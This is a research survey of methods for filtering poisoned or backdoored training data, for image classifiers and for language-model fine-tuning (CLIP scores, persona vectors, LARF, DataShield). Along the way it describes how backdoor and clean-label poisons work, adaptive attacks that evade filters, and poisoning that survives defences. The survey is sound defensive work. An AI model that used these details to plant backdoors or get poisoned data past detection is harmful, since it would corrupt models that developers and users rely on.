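A downloaded CLIP model can check labels without any training on the suspect data. CLIP-Guided Defense, or CGD, which Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, introduced, gives each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ the score

$$s_i^{\text{CLIP}}=-\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

This "entropy score" is the usual classification loss for the label that came with the image. If a stamped image of a frog is labeled "ship" and CLIP gives that label a probability of 1%, the image scores 4.6. An image of a real ship scores 0.05 if CLIP gives the same label a probability of 95%.

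A stamped photograph of a real ship also scores about 0.05 if the stamp hardly affects CLIP. Its label is correct, so the score doesn't reveal the poisoning. The method therefore detects clean-label backdoors with a second signal, from a suspect model trained on the poisoned dataset. This model quickly learns to classify the stamped images with great confidence because the trigger always comes with the same label. After five passes through the data, an unusually low loss on an image in the suspect model is a sign of poisoning.

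The defender ranks all images by each loss. An image is suspect if its CLIP loss is in the highest 10% or its suspect-model loss is in the lowest 10%. It counts as clean if its CLIP loss is outside the highest 20% and its suspect-model loss is outside the lowest 20%. The remaining images belong to neither set. The defender can do this using the class names and the dataset's own labels, without anyone having to verify images.

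These are fixed shares, so CGD flags between 10% and 20% of any dataset, including one with no poisoned images. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, most attacks poisoned 5% of the data, so at least half of the images flagged for those attacks were clean. CGD still trains on the flagged images. It fine-tunes the suspect model on the clean set, and on the suspect set it trains the model away from the given labels and moves its outputs towards CLIP's.

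Across 11 backdoors on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Xu and colleagues also repeated the procedure with each signal alone, and the table shows the resulting attack success rates.

| Type of backdoor | CLIP only | Suspect model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, wrong label | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Trigger varies or comes with decoy images, wrong label | 4.7% | 57.7% | 0.3% |
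| Trigger, correct label | 46.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Unaltered image, wrong label | 3.6% | 38.7% | 0.2% |

Each signal compensates for the other's weaknesses. The 46.4% figure may overstate how well the CLIP score filters clean-label poisons, which succeeded about 96% of the time without a defence. Fine-tuning could account for some of the fall in attack success, because it moves the model towards CLIP's predictions whether or not the score identified the poisons.

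CGD also depends on how well CLIP handles the type of image being filtered. On SVHN's photographs of house numbers, the original CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and one backdoor attack still succeeded every time after CGD. With a CLIP model trained on more data, which reached 38.8% accuracy, the attack's success rate fell to 2.6%. On medical images with two classes, switching from the general model to one trained on medical literature reduced the same attack's success rate from 69.5% to 6.1%.

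CLIP doesn't need to be accurate for the defence to work, as long as its wrong answers are still informative. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until it classified only 11.6% of CIFAR-100 correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. The attacks they tested still succeeded at most 5% of the time. They assume that CLIP is clean, but the defence also worked in a small test with a backdoored CLIP model.

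They also tested attacks designed to evade the defence. Some hid random parts of the trigger in the training images or made it fainter, so that the suspect model would learn it less confidently. Others blended two classes in one image and gave it the label of a third, to make CLIP's prediction less certain. After CGD, the attack success rates were at most 2.4%. CLIP may be unable to classify a blend of a frog and a truck as either one, but it still gives the false label "ship" a low probability.

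### Clean-label poisons as a distant group

Sabolić and colleagues take a different approach to clean-label backdoors, arguing that these attacks have to alter images heavily because they cannot rely on a false label. The alterations move the poisons away from the data manifold, the part of feature space that natural images occupy. A wrong-label backdoor needs only a small trigger, so its poisons can stay on the manifold.

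They train a ResNet-18 by self-supervision on the suspect images, without using the labels. The supplement to *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* sets out the filter that follows:

1. Connect each image to its 50 nearest neighbours in feature space.
2. Divide the resulting network of images into $K+1$ communities, groups with many connections inside them, where $K$ is the number of classes.
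3. Measure the average distance from each community to the others.
4. Remove the most distant community if its average distance exceeds a threshold, 0.275 in the experiments. Otherwise keep everything.

The extra community can hold the poisoned examples separately from the clean ones. The threshold lets the defender keep all of a clean dataset, whereas a quota would remove some examples even if none were poisoned.

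This filter is the first stage of a larger method, VIBE. The second stage deals with wrong labels by training a classifier while estimating the correct label of every remaining image. On CIFAR-10, the filter made a large difference to the three clean-label attacks.

| Attack | Attack success, VIBE without the filter | With the filter | Test accuracy without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
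| BadNets (wrong labels) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Label-consistent | 14.0% | 6.0% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| SIG, a wave pattern | 45.0% | 14.7% | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| CLBA | 89.3% | 14.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% |

Together, the filter and the estimated labels detected nearly all the label-consistent poisons, but they also flagged 2% of the clean images. If the poisons made up 2.5% of the data, as in the main experiments, a little under half of the flagged images were clean.

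The manifold explanation is less certain than these results. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* also studied the label-consistent attack and found that self-supervised learning separated the attack's poisons into different areas, which would leave no single community to remove. Sabolić and colleagues used a different self-supervised method, and their encoder was trained on 1,250 images with the same strong trigger. It may have grouped the poisons because they shared that trigger, so an encoder trained without it might not group them.

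The threshold also needs a better test. Values between 0.25 and 0.30 gave almost identical results, but they were compared only against BadNets, where the filter has nothing to remove. The poisons from a clean-label attack with smaller alterations could fall below all of these values.

When Sabolić and colleagues separately tested frozen general-purpose encoders, the clean-label attack known as label-consistent succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an ordinary linear head on DINOv2 features. The full VIBE method, with a head in place of the trained network, reduced the average attack success rate over seven backdoors from 6.7% to 0.1% and raised accuracy from 98.1% to 99.3%.

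### A detector trained on known alterations

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, treat detection as ordinary classification. They pass images through ImageBind, a downloaded encoder with 1.2 billion parameters that places images, text, sound and other kinds of data in one feature space. They then train a small classifier on the features of images marked "normal" or "poisoned". The defender doesn't need class labels but does need examples of both normal and poisoned images, and can make the poisoned ones in advance.

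Gupta and Passerone drew their main training set from 500 normal ImageNet photographs and 500 altered ones. A support vector machine trained on as few as 100 of these images separated the rest perfectly. Random forests, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours were also at least 96% accurate wherever they report a figure. The support vector machine remained the best of the four on a larger ImageNet set and on two collections of faces.

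These results provide little evidence about data poisoning, however. The images are adversarial examples, altered to make an already trained model misclassify them. Gupta and Passerone did not train any model on them, so there is no attack success rate to compare. The changes were also large, up to 0.1 per pixel value, or 25.5/255 on the usual scale.

Detection was weaker for images from the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. This weakness is expected in a detector trained on known attacks, and Gupta and Passerone propose adding a separate detector for each new type of attack. SAGE has less of this problem because its known poisons come from the suspect dataset.

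### Filtering before fine-tuning

The main practical difference between these methods is whether they need a model trained on the suspect data.

| Method | Encoder | Is the encoder assumed clean? | What the defender supplies | Training on suspect data first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier scores | CLIP, trained by the defender | No, it learns from the poisons | Image-caption pairs | Yes, a full CLIP model |
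| CGD | Downloaded CLIP | Yes | Class names and the given labels | Yes, a classifier |
| Distant-community filter | ResNet-18, self-supervised | No, it learns from the poisons | Number of classes | Yes, without labels |
| ImageBind detector | Downloaded ImageBind | Yes | Examples of normal and altered images | No |

As published, only the ImageBind detector filters the data before fine-tuning. A developer could also filter with the CLIP score alone, which takes one pass through the data. This should catch many wrong-label poisons, along with accidental labelling errors and unusual clean images.

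Whether the CLIP score would catch triggerless poisons probably depends on which encoder the attacker used. Suppose a developer trains a head on CLIP's features, and the attacker alters a ship image so that its CLIP features nearly match a frog's. CLIP should then give the label "ship" a low probability, which exposes the poison. If the attacker matched the features in a ResNet-18 instead, CLIP may still give "ship" a high probability, and the image would pass the check even though it works against the ResNet-18. Bullseye polytope poisons are harder to catch in either case because the individual poisons need not lie close to the frog in feature space.

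None of these works tests collision or polytope attacks. Sabolić and colleagues do report in their supplement that VIBE reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 50% to 0%, but they tested the complete training method, so the result does not show whether VIBE's filter removed the poisons.

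## Filtering text before a language model is fine-tuned

A developer about to fine-tune a language model already has a large encoder, the model itself, and can use it to filter the data before training.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers outputs a list of numbers, called a hidden activation, for every token. In Llama 2 7B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A training example consists of a prompt and a response and may contain hundreds of tokens, but a filter needs a single point for each example. The defender therefore chooses a layer and either takes the activation at one token or averages the activations over the response's tokens.

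The choice of token matters because these models process text from left to right, so an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. The activation at the last token of the prompt contains nothing about the response, while the one at the last token of the response can reflect the whole example. Averaging activations over the response covers all of it but dilutes the effect of short passages. If the activations of 10 tokens out of 100 shift by 5 units in some direction, the average moves by 0.5.

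The class-based tests used on images cannot be applied directly to open-ended text, where the response takes the place of the label and almost every response is different. Deep k-NN would have no labels to count among the neighbours, and there would be no class centroids to compare. Filters for open-ended text instead search the whole dataset for a direction in feature space that reveals poisoned examples, or compare each example with reference examples that the defender supplies.

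Researchers have tested these filters on three kinds of bad data. Any reader can recognise openly harmful examples, such as a question about arson with a helpful answer. Backdoor examples contain a trigger. Harmless-looking examples would pass a reader's check, but training on them makes the model behave worse on unrelated questions. A filter's success on one kind is weak evidence that it will work on the others.

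### Backdoors in text classifiers

Early work on text concerned classifiers, which have a small set of labels. Activation clustering handled poisoned film reviews in 2018. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022) introduced CUBE, a simple filter that clusters the training data in representation space and removes the outliers. The paper reported that CUBE effectively removed poisoned examples from a dataset.

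Later tests used the same setting. *SEEP* (2024) compared defences against four backdoors in datasets of film reviews, offensive language and news topics. The older defences in the comparison included activation clustering and a method that used the representations of verified clean examples. The detector in DUP, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, however, measures distances between features without relying on classes.

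Clustering can group poisoned examples by a trigger they share. Harmful answers about arson, fraud and smuggling may have no words in common, so a filter for them works only if the model represents harmfulness itself.

### Harmful examples along a leading direction

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, assume that harmful examples lie farther from the average than benign ones, in a few shared directions. Their method, SAFT, subtracts the dataset's average activation $\mu$ from each example's activation $z_i$ and finds the $k$ perpendicular directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ with the greatest variance. The score is

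$$s_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((z_i-\mu)\cdot v_j\big)^2 ,$$

and SAFT removes every example whose score exceeds a threshold. With $k=1$ this is the spectral-signature score, computed once for the whole dataset instead of separately for each class. The defender needs 100 labelled examples to choose $k$ and the threshold.

For their tests, Choi and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a collection that labels each pair "harmful" or "benign". Openly harmful pairs made up 10% to 30% of each set. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B on these sets, then recorded the percentage of each model's responses to test questions that a separate moderation model classified as harmful. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

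| Harmful share of the data | No filter | Random removal of as many examples | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.2% | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 39.4% | 37.6% | 29.1% |
| 30% | 40.9% | 37.5% | 29.6% |

SAFT lowered harmfulness more than random removal did at every level, and helpfulness scores hardly changed. However, it was a mediocre detector. With 30% harmful data and $k=1$, it found 59% of the harmful examples, and 54% of the examples it removed were harmful. In a set of 3,000, it would remove about 530 of the 900 harmful examples and 450 of the 2,100 benign ones. Removing the same number at random would remove about 295 harmful examples. At larger values of $k$, SAFT found more harmful examples but was less precise. At $k=4$, it found 76% of them but discarded more than half of the dataset.

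When Choi and colleagues removed exactly the examples labelled harmful, as a perfect filter would, the fine-tuned model still gave harmful responses 32.0% of the time, slightly more often than with SAFT. They conclude that some examples labelled benign also make the model less safe and that SAFT removes some of these.

This may be because SAFT reads the activation at the start of the response, where Choi and colleagues found better separation than at the end. The activation there reflects the prompt and little or nothing of the response, so SAFT probably removes provocative questions regardless of how they are answered. A question about arson would score nearly the same whether the response refused or gave instructions. SAFT would probably also have difficulty detecting a harmful response to an innocent prompt.

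The leading direction also depends on what else is in the dataset. By the formula used for spectral signatures, harmful examples at a distance $D$ from the benign ones add $0.21D^2$ to the variance if they make up 30% of the data, but only about $0.01D^2$ if they make up 1%. If half the examples were computer code and half were recipes, and these two groups were also a distance $D$ apart, the difference between them would add $0.25D^2$, and the leading direction would separate code from recipes. BeaverTails is favourable in this respect because it was made for research on harmfulness.

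Another test used 3,000 dialogues from a different dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an unknown share of which were harmful. SAFT lowered harmfulness from 18.7% to 14.8%, but removing dialogues at random lowered it to 16.3%, more than half of SAFT's improvement.

### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even if the new data contain nothing harmful. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LARF, a two-stage filter for finding the ordinary examples that most weaken a model's refusals.

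The defender first chooses the most safety-sensitive layer, meaning the one with the greatest effect on refusals. To find it, the defender makes the weights of one layer at a time 10% or 20% larger, then smaller, and counts how often the model refuses 110 harmless requests that contain alarming verbs, such as "kill time". The most sensitive layer was layer 13 in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5 7B.

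The defender then takes 100 harmful prompts and pairs each with both a refusal and a harmful answer. Averaging the final-token activations at the chosen layer gives a safe reference point $r_{\text{safe}}$ and an unsafe one $r_{\text{unsafe}}$. An example with final-token activation $r_i$ gets the score

$$\text{score}_i=\mathrm{sim}(r_i,r_{\text{unsafe}})-\mathrm{sim}(r_i,r_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. Both reference points come from the same prompts, so the subtraction largely cancels the effect of their subject matter and leaves the contrast between complying and refusing. Using the unsafe reference alone ranked the examples less well.

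Ordinary examples aren't labeled as good or bad, so nobody can calculate what share of the bad ones LARF finds. Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, or 1,000 random ones. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two common collections of instructions and responses. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed T-Core, repeated the test in *DataShield* to compare LARF with their own filter. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

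| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca, Li and colleagues | Alpaca, Zhang and colleagues | Dolly, Li and colleagues | Dolly, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 9.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 random examples | 18.5% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 with the highest LARF scores | 39.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 with the lowest LARF scores | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The two teams got very different results for random Dolly examples, but both found a large gap between examples from the top and the bottom of LARF's ranking, so the ranking clearly helps predict what fine-tuning will do.

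Some of that information may be response length. The top 1,000 Alpaca responses for Llama 3 averaged 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset and 47 for the bottom 1,000. About half of the top group were point-by-point answers, nearly twice the usual share. Li and colleagues suggest that long, detailed answers disrupt the model's tendency to refuse briefly. But longer responses also give the model more text to train on, and Li and colleagues do not compare LARF with a filter that removes the longest responses.

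Removing examples had a smaller effect than these extremes suggest. In a separate test, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each from collections of programming tasks, medical questions and mathematics, removed the 2,000 with the highest scores, and compared this with random removal. They then gave the models harmful requests from DirectHarm4, a set chosen to challenge fine-tuned models, and measured how often a GPT-4o judge gave the responses the worst harm rating. LARF lowered this rate from 28% to 22% for Llama 3 with programming data, and from 25.8% to 20.5% for Qwen2.5 with medical data. With mathematics data, the difference was less than one percentage point for all three models. The filter barely affected the models' ability at the tasks.

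LARF takes half an hour on one GPU to rank the examples in Alpaca. Li and colleagues say that filtering alone cannot fully prevent the loss of safety and recommend combining it with safer training methods.

### Projecting responses onto a trait

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper from Anthropic, extend the idea from refusal to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The method starts from a description of the trait and collects activations from responses that show it and from responses that do not. The persona vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

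To screen training data, the defender compares each training response $y_i$ with the response $y_i'$ that the model already gives to the same prompt $x_i$. With $a(x,y)$ as the activation for a prompt and response, the score is the projection difference

$$I(x_i,y_i)=v\cdot\big[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\big].$$

A high score means that training on the example would pull the model towards the trait. If a training response has a projection of 3.0 and the model's own response has 2.8, the score is only 0.2, and training on the example should change the model little. If the projections are 2.0 and −1.0, the score is 3.0. A simpler version, the vector filter, ignores the model's own response and would rank the first example higher.

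*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the corresponding trait. The 2025 paper proposed using the projection onto that vector to flag suspicious datasets before training.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show why a projection can predict the effect of training at all. They start from influence functions, which *Delta-Influence* used to trace poisons. For the activation along $v$, the influence of a training example has the form

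$$v^\top J_{\text{test}}\,H^{-1}J_{\text{train}}^\top\,g .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its activation. The matrices $J_{\text{test}}$ and $J_{\text{train}}$ describe how the activations on a later test question and on the training example depend on the weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Replacing $H$ and then $J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^\top$ with the identity matrix leaves only $v\cdot g$. Replacing $g$ with the difference between the two responses' activations gives the projection difference.

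The second replacement amounts to assuming that a training step moves the activation on every later question by the same amount as on the training example. This assumption is more plausible when the training example and the later questions are similar.

Kowal and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics solutions with mistakes. Each dataset was half bad examples and half good ones. The opinions and bad medical advice are openly harmful, but a reader would probably regard the faulty mathematics as harmless. Training on such narrow data can still make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked the examples by score, removed the top ones, retrained the model and had another model rate how "evil" or sycophantic its answers were.

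Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the ratings substantially. Projection worked well for opinions and medical advice, and did better there than ordinary influence functions. It was less reliable for data further from the test questions, which is consistent with the derivation. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples. A method that used the persona vector but kept the gradients did best throughout. It took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for projection difference and 57 for the vector filter.

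Another test used OASST1, a real collection of human-written conversations of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all of its English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. The evil ratings were low in every case and rose with the amount of training data, so part of the benefit may come from training on less data.

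### A projection for compliance

DataShield has the same aims as LARF and uses the persona vector formula. Zhang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on ordinary data could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, but had become more likely to comply with both. They therefore use 100 harmful prompts to compute a compliance direction, which is the average activation for harmful answers minus the average for refusals. Each response's activation is averaged over its tokens.

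The score is again the projection of the training response minus the projection of the model's own response. Generating a response to every prompt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues instead use the activation at the prompt's last token to stand in for the model's response. They choose the layer where complying and refusing responses overlap least along the compliance direction. Choosing the layer this way avoids the repeated weight changes that LARF requires.

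They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 10,000 examples, with and without the 20% that each filter scored highest. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers to DirectHarm4 requests. Before fine-tuning, the model did so 11% of the time.

| Filter | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| LARF | 39.5% | 50.3% |
| DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% |

Both filters prevented a large part of the damage, but the model remained much less safe than before fine-tuning, especially with Dolly. The comparison does not include removing 20% of the data at random. Some results for the other two models may also be unreliable, because identical sets of figures appear under different models and filters, which looks like a copying error.

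### False statements with the same projection

Persona vectors may detect a problem in a dataset without predicting how much harm the dataset will do. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on false versions of 12 recent news facts. For each fact, they wrote one dataset that asserted the false version and another that described a coherent world in which it was true. Neither dataset contained harmful content. The datasets of plain assertions made the model more misaligned on unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the model continued to represent the true version internally while stating the false one.

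Of the ordinary content filters, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Both kinds of false data had higher projections than matched true data onto persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the projections were about the same for the two kinds, so they did not show which would misalign the model more.

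In other experiments, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on increasingly wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The projections rose with the misalignment, which in mathematics went from 4% of answers to more than 60%. A projection can therefore rank datasets correctly when falsehood and harm increase together, but can fail when they do not. The test with news facts subtracted the projection of the matched true data instead of that of the model's own responses, and it compared whole datasets, so it does not directly measure how well projection difference would pick out individual examples.

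### Triggers, preference data and text-level defences

The tests of SAFT, LARF, DataShield and the persona-vector filters described here did not include backdoor examples with a trigger. A triggered response might still score highly if it openly shows the trait the filter measures. If it looks like an ordinary answer, there is no obvious reason why a filter using a harmfulness or compliance direction would flag it.

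These filters also deal mainly with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate one response to each prompt. Another common method trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear how SAFT would apply to such pairs. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) studies this method in Llama 3.1 8B, using preference data poisoned to encourage a chosen trait. One of its countermeasures filters individual tokens instead of removing whole examples.

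*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of poisoning that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, although one defence, a classifier trained on known poisons, blocked one of the attack's four versions. One of the 11 was a control that removed examples at random. Four others used representations: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest (a general method for finding outliers). These four took their features from a separate sentence encoder, and none of the 11 used the activations of the model about to be fine-tuned.

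The result is strong evidence against relying on text inspection or general-purpose sentence features, but it does not show whether SAFT, LARF or persona vectors would detect the same poisoning. A sentence encoder may not represent the traits that a persona vector measures, and nobody appears to have published the comparison.

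## What the filters assume about the data and the encoder

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every filter needs assumptions about the data, because a backdoor trigger can be an ordinary feature. To show this, they generated images of hats and pasted them onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, leaving the label "cat" unchanged. A photograph of a cat in a hat is not suspicious in itself, but a model trained on these data became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else.

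An attacker may not have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball". Earlier work on CIFAR-10 found that antlers make a model more likely to predict "deer".

Suppose a shipping line paints a yellow star on its funnels, and 50 of the 5,000 ship photographs in a dataset show it. No other class has the star, so a model may learn that a star means "ship", and someone could paste one onto a photograph of a frog to have it classified as a ship. Now suppose an attacker pastes the same star onto 50 ship photographs instead. If the editing is good enough, the two datasets can contain the same images, and a filter has to treat them alike even though the star got there in different ways.

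Classical methods for removing outliers avoid this problem by assuming that clean data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a formal limit on detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector receives the training set and the exact distribution of clean data, and must decide whether an attacker replaced some of the examples. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for any detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing.

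For example, an attacker could secretly pick one in a thousand of all possible clean images and draw poisons only from those. Each poison is an ordinary clean image, so a defender could notice the restriction only if images repeated more often than expected by chance. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, detecting this would require a training set with a number of images thousands of digits long.

But these poisons would not plant a backdoor. The theorem only requires the poisons to come from a different distribution, whether or not they affect the model. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific cases. By contrast, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves that no poisoned example can be exchangeable with clean data, meaning that swapping the two must change the statistics of the data. Its test needs some clean data for comparison.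 A similar guarantee for nearest-neighbour tests in feature space would need further assumptions about the distribution.

Clean reference data can provide a baseline that the suspect dataset lacks. In the star example, 1% of the ships in the suspect dataset have a star. If a trusted sample of 300 ship photographs contained no stars, a true rate of 1% would be unlikely, and the defender would have good reason to suspect tampering.

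Identifying the trigger is a different problem from filtering. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned data, a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. This assumes the defender already has the triggered examples that a filter is supposed to find.

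### The backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's success, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as having a star. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on images with the feature when its training set contains exactly $k$ other images with it. The output is the margin, the score for the image's given label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is

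$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the gain from one more training image with the feature. The assumption is that the backdoor has a greater strength than any other feature found in the same number of images, when all are measured with the same share of those images in the training set.

For a stamped frog labelled "ship", the margin for that label is low when no other training image has the stamp, because the model classifies the image as a frog. If the attack works, the margin is high once all the poisoned images are present, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If the margin rose more steeply for another equally common feature, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the backdoor first.

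A genuine star on a ship should be weaker by this measure. The model can already recognise the ship by its hull, so more stars add little to the margin, even if a star can still fool the model on a picture of a frog. The filter would therefore tend to rank a wrong-label backdoor above the genuine marking. If an attacker pasted the star onto real ships, the filter could not distinguish the two, because the images and their effects would be the same.

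Nobody can list every feature of a dataset, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how training images affect one another. They trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and used the results to predict each image's margin from the other images in the training set. Poisoned images with the same trigger raise one another's margins. The filter scores every image by searching for groups with large mutual effects, then usually removes the highest-scoring 10%. It would also remove 10% of a clean dataset, starting with the images that share the strongest genuine features.

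In seven of the eight backdoors tested, a randomly chosen poison had at least a 97% chance of having a higher estimated backdoor strength than a random clean image. In the eighth, a wrong-label attack on 5% of the data, the chance was only 61%. Half of the 2,500 poisons were already enough to teach the backdoor completely, so adding one more made no difference and its measured strength was zero. Training on smaller random subsets, each with 30% of the data, raised the chance to 99%. The assumption can therefore fail because an attack is too successful, and a defender who doesn't know the number of poisons can't be sure which subset size to use.

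After filtering and retraining, accuracy on triggered images was within one point of accuracy on clean images in all eight attacks, but clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. With spectral signatures, accuracy on triggered images stayed below 32% in three of the four wrong-label attacks. Training 100,000 heads on frozen features would take far less computation than training 100,000 networks, but Khaddaj and colleagues tested only whole networks.

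### What each filter takes for granted

The other image filters make more specific assumptions. The table describes each filter as its inventors published or tested it, and a dash means the filter has no such requirement.

| Filter | Clean examples of a class gather together | Poisons are a minority of | Poisons lie near another class | Most labels are right | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | Yes, in one or more groups | Their neighbourhood | Yes | Yes | Must be clean |
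| Centroid distance | Yes, around one centre | Their class | – | Yes | Must be clean |
| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Yes | Their class | – | Yes | Trained on the suspect data |
| Activation clustering | Yes | Their class | – | Yes | Trained on the suspect data |
| FLARE | –, but poisons form the tightest group | – | – | – | Trained on the suspect data |
| Characteristic vectors | Yes, around one centre | Their class, unless they lie very close to another | Yes | Yes | Must be clean |
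| SAGE | Yes, near a verified example | – | – | – | Must be clean |
| Topological invariance sifting | Yes, at every layer used | Their class | – | Yes | May have a backdoor |
| CLIP label score | – | – | Yes, as CLIP sees it | – | Must be clean |

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that poisoned and clean examples were separable across a diverse set of existing backdoor attacks, but that attackers who know the filter can prevent this separation.

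### Unusual clean examples and small subgroups

The examples of a class form a group in feature space when the encoder has learned to ignore the differences among them. Real classes often have one large group and several small ones, so a filter that looks for small or distant groups can flag a clean group as poisoned.

Any defence that gives a strict guarantee must accept some loss of this kind. If a model's answers must stay the same whichever 50 training images an attacker changes, they cannot depend on a pattern that appears in only 50 images. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a model needs for good accuracy are this rare, so defences with such guarantees can cover only small attacks.

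Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured the problem on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The rarest group is water birds on land. The researchers added a wrong-label backdoor and applied GEORGE, a method meant to help rare groups. GEORGE clusters a network's features within each class, much as activation clustering does, and gives the smallest clusters more weight in training.

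The smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poisons, 12.5% of the common groups and 93.4% of the rarest group, water birds on land. A filter that removed this cluster would have removed nearly all of those birds. GEORGE instead gave the cluster, including its poisons, extra weight in training, which raised the attack success rate to 15.8%. The rate was 0.4% when the researchers kept the poisons out of the group that received extra weight.

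Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested EPIC, the filter that removes isolated examples during training, and found that it removed the rarest group at about the same rate as the poisons. They compared it with a version that could not remove rare images. The second dataset was CelebA, a collection of face images. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy on the worst group, rare images protected | With standard EPIC | Overall accuracy, rare images protected | With standard EPIC |
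|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, wrong-label backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group's accuracy | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, wrong-label backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

The Waterbirds differences are small compared with the variation across the three runs of each experiment, but the CelebA difference is clear. Overall accuracy rose slightly, so it does not reveal that difference. EPIC looks for isolated gradients rather than isolated features, so these figures are indirect evidence about the other filters, to which the clustering result applies more directly.

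Filters that use a trusted set may have the same problem. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect so because a set of 10 to 1,000 examples is unlikely to contain enough members of a rare group, but they did not test this. A set balanced across groups might help. Tests of SAGE are consistent with this, since it lost far fewer clean images when its verified examples covered every class. To build a balanced set, however, a defender would have to know which subgroups exist within each class. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), which identifies poisons by how their loss changes during training, also warns that its method may flag the smallest classes most often.

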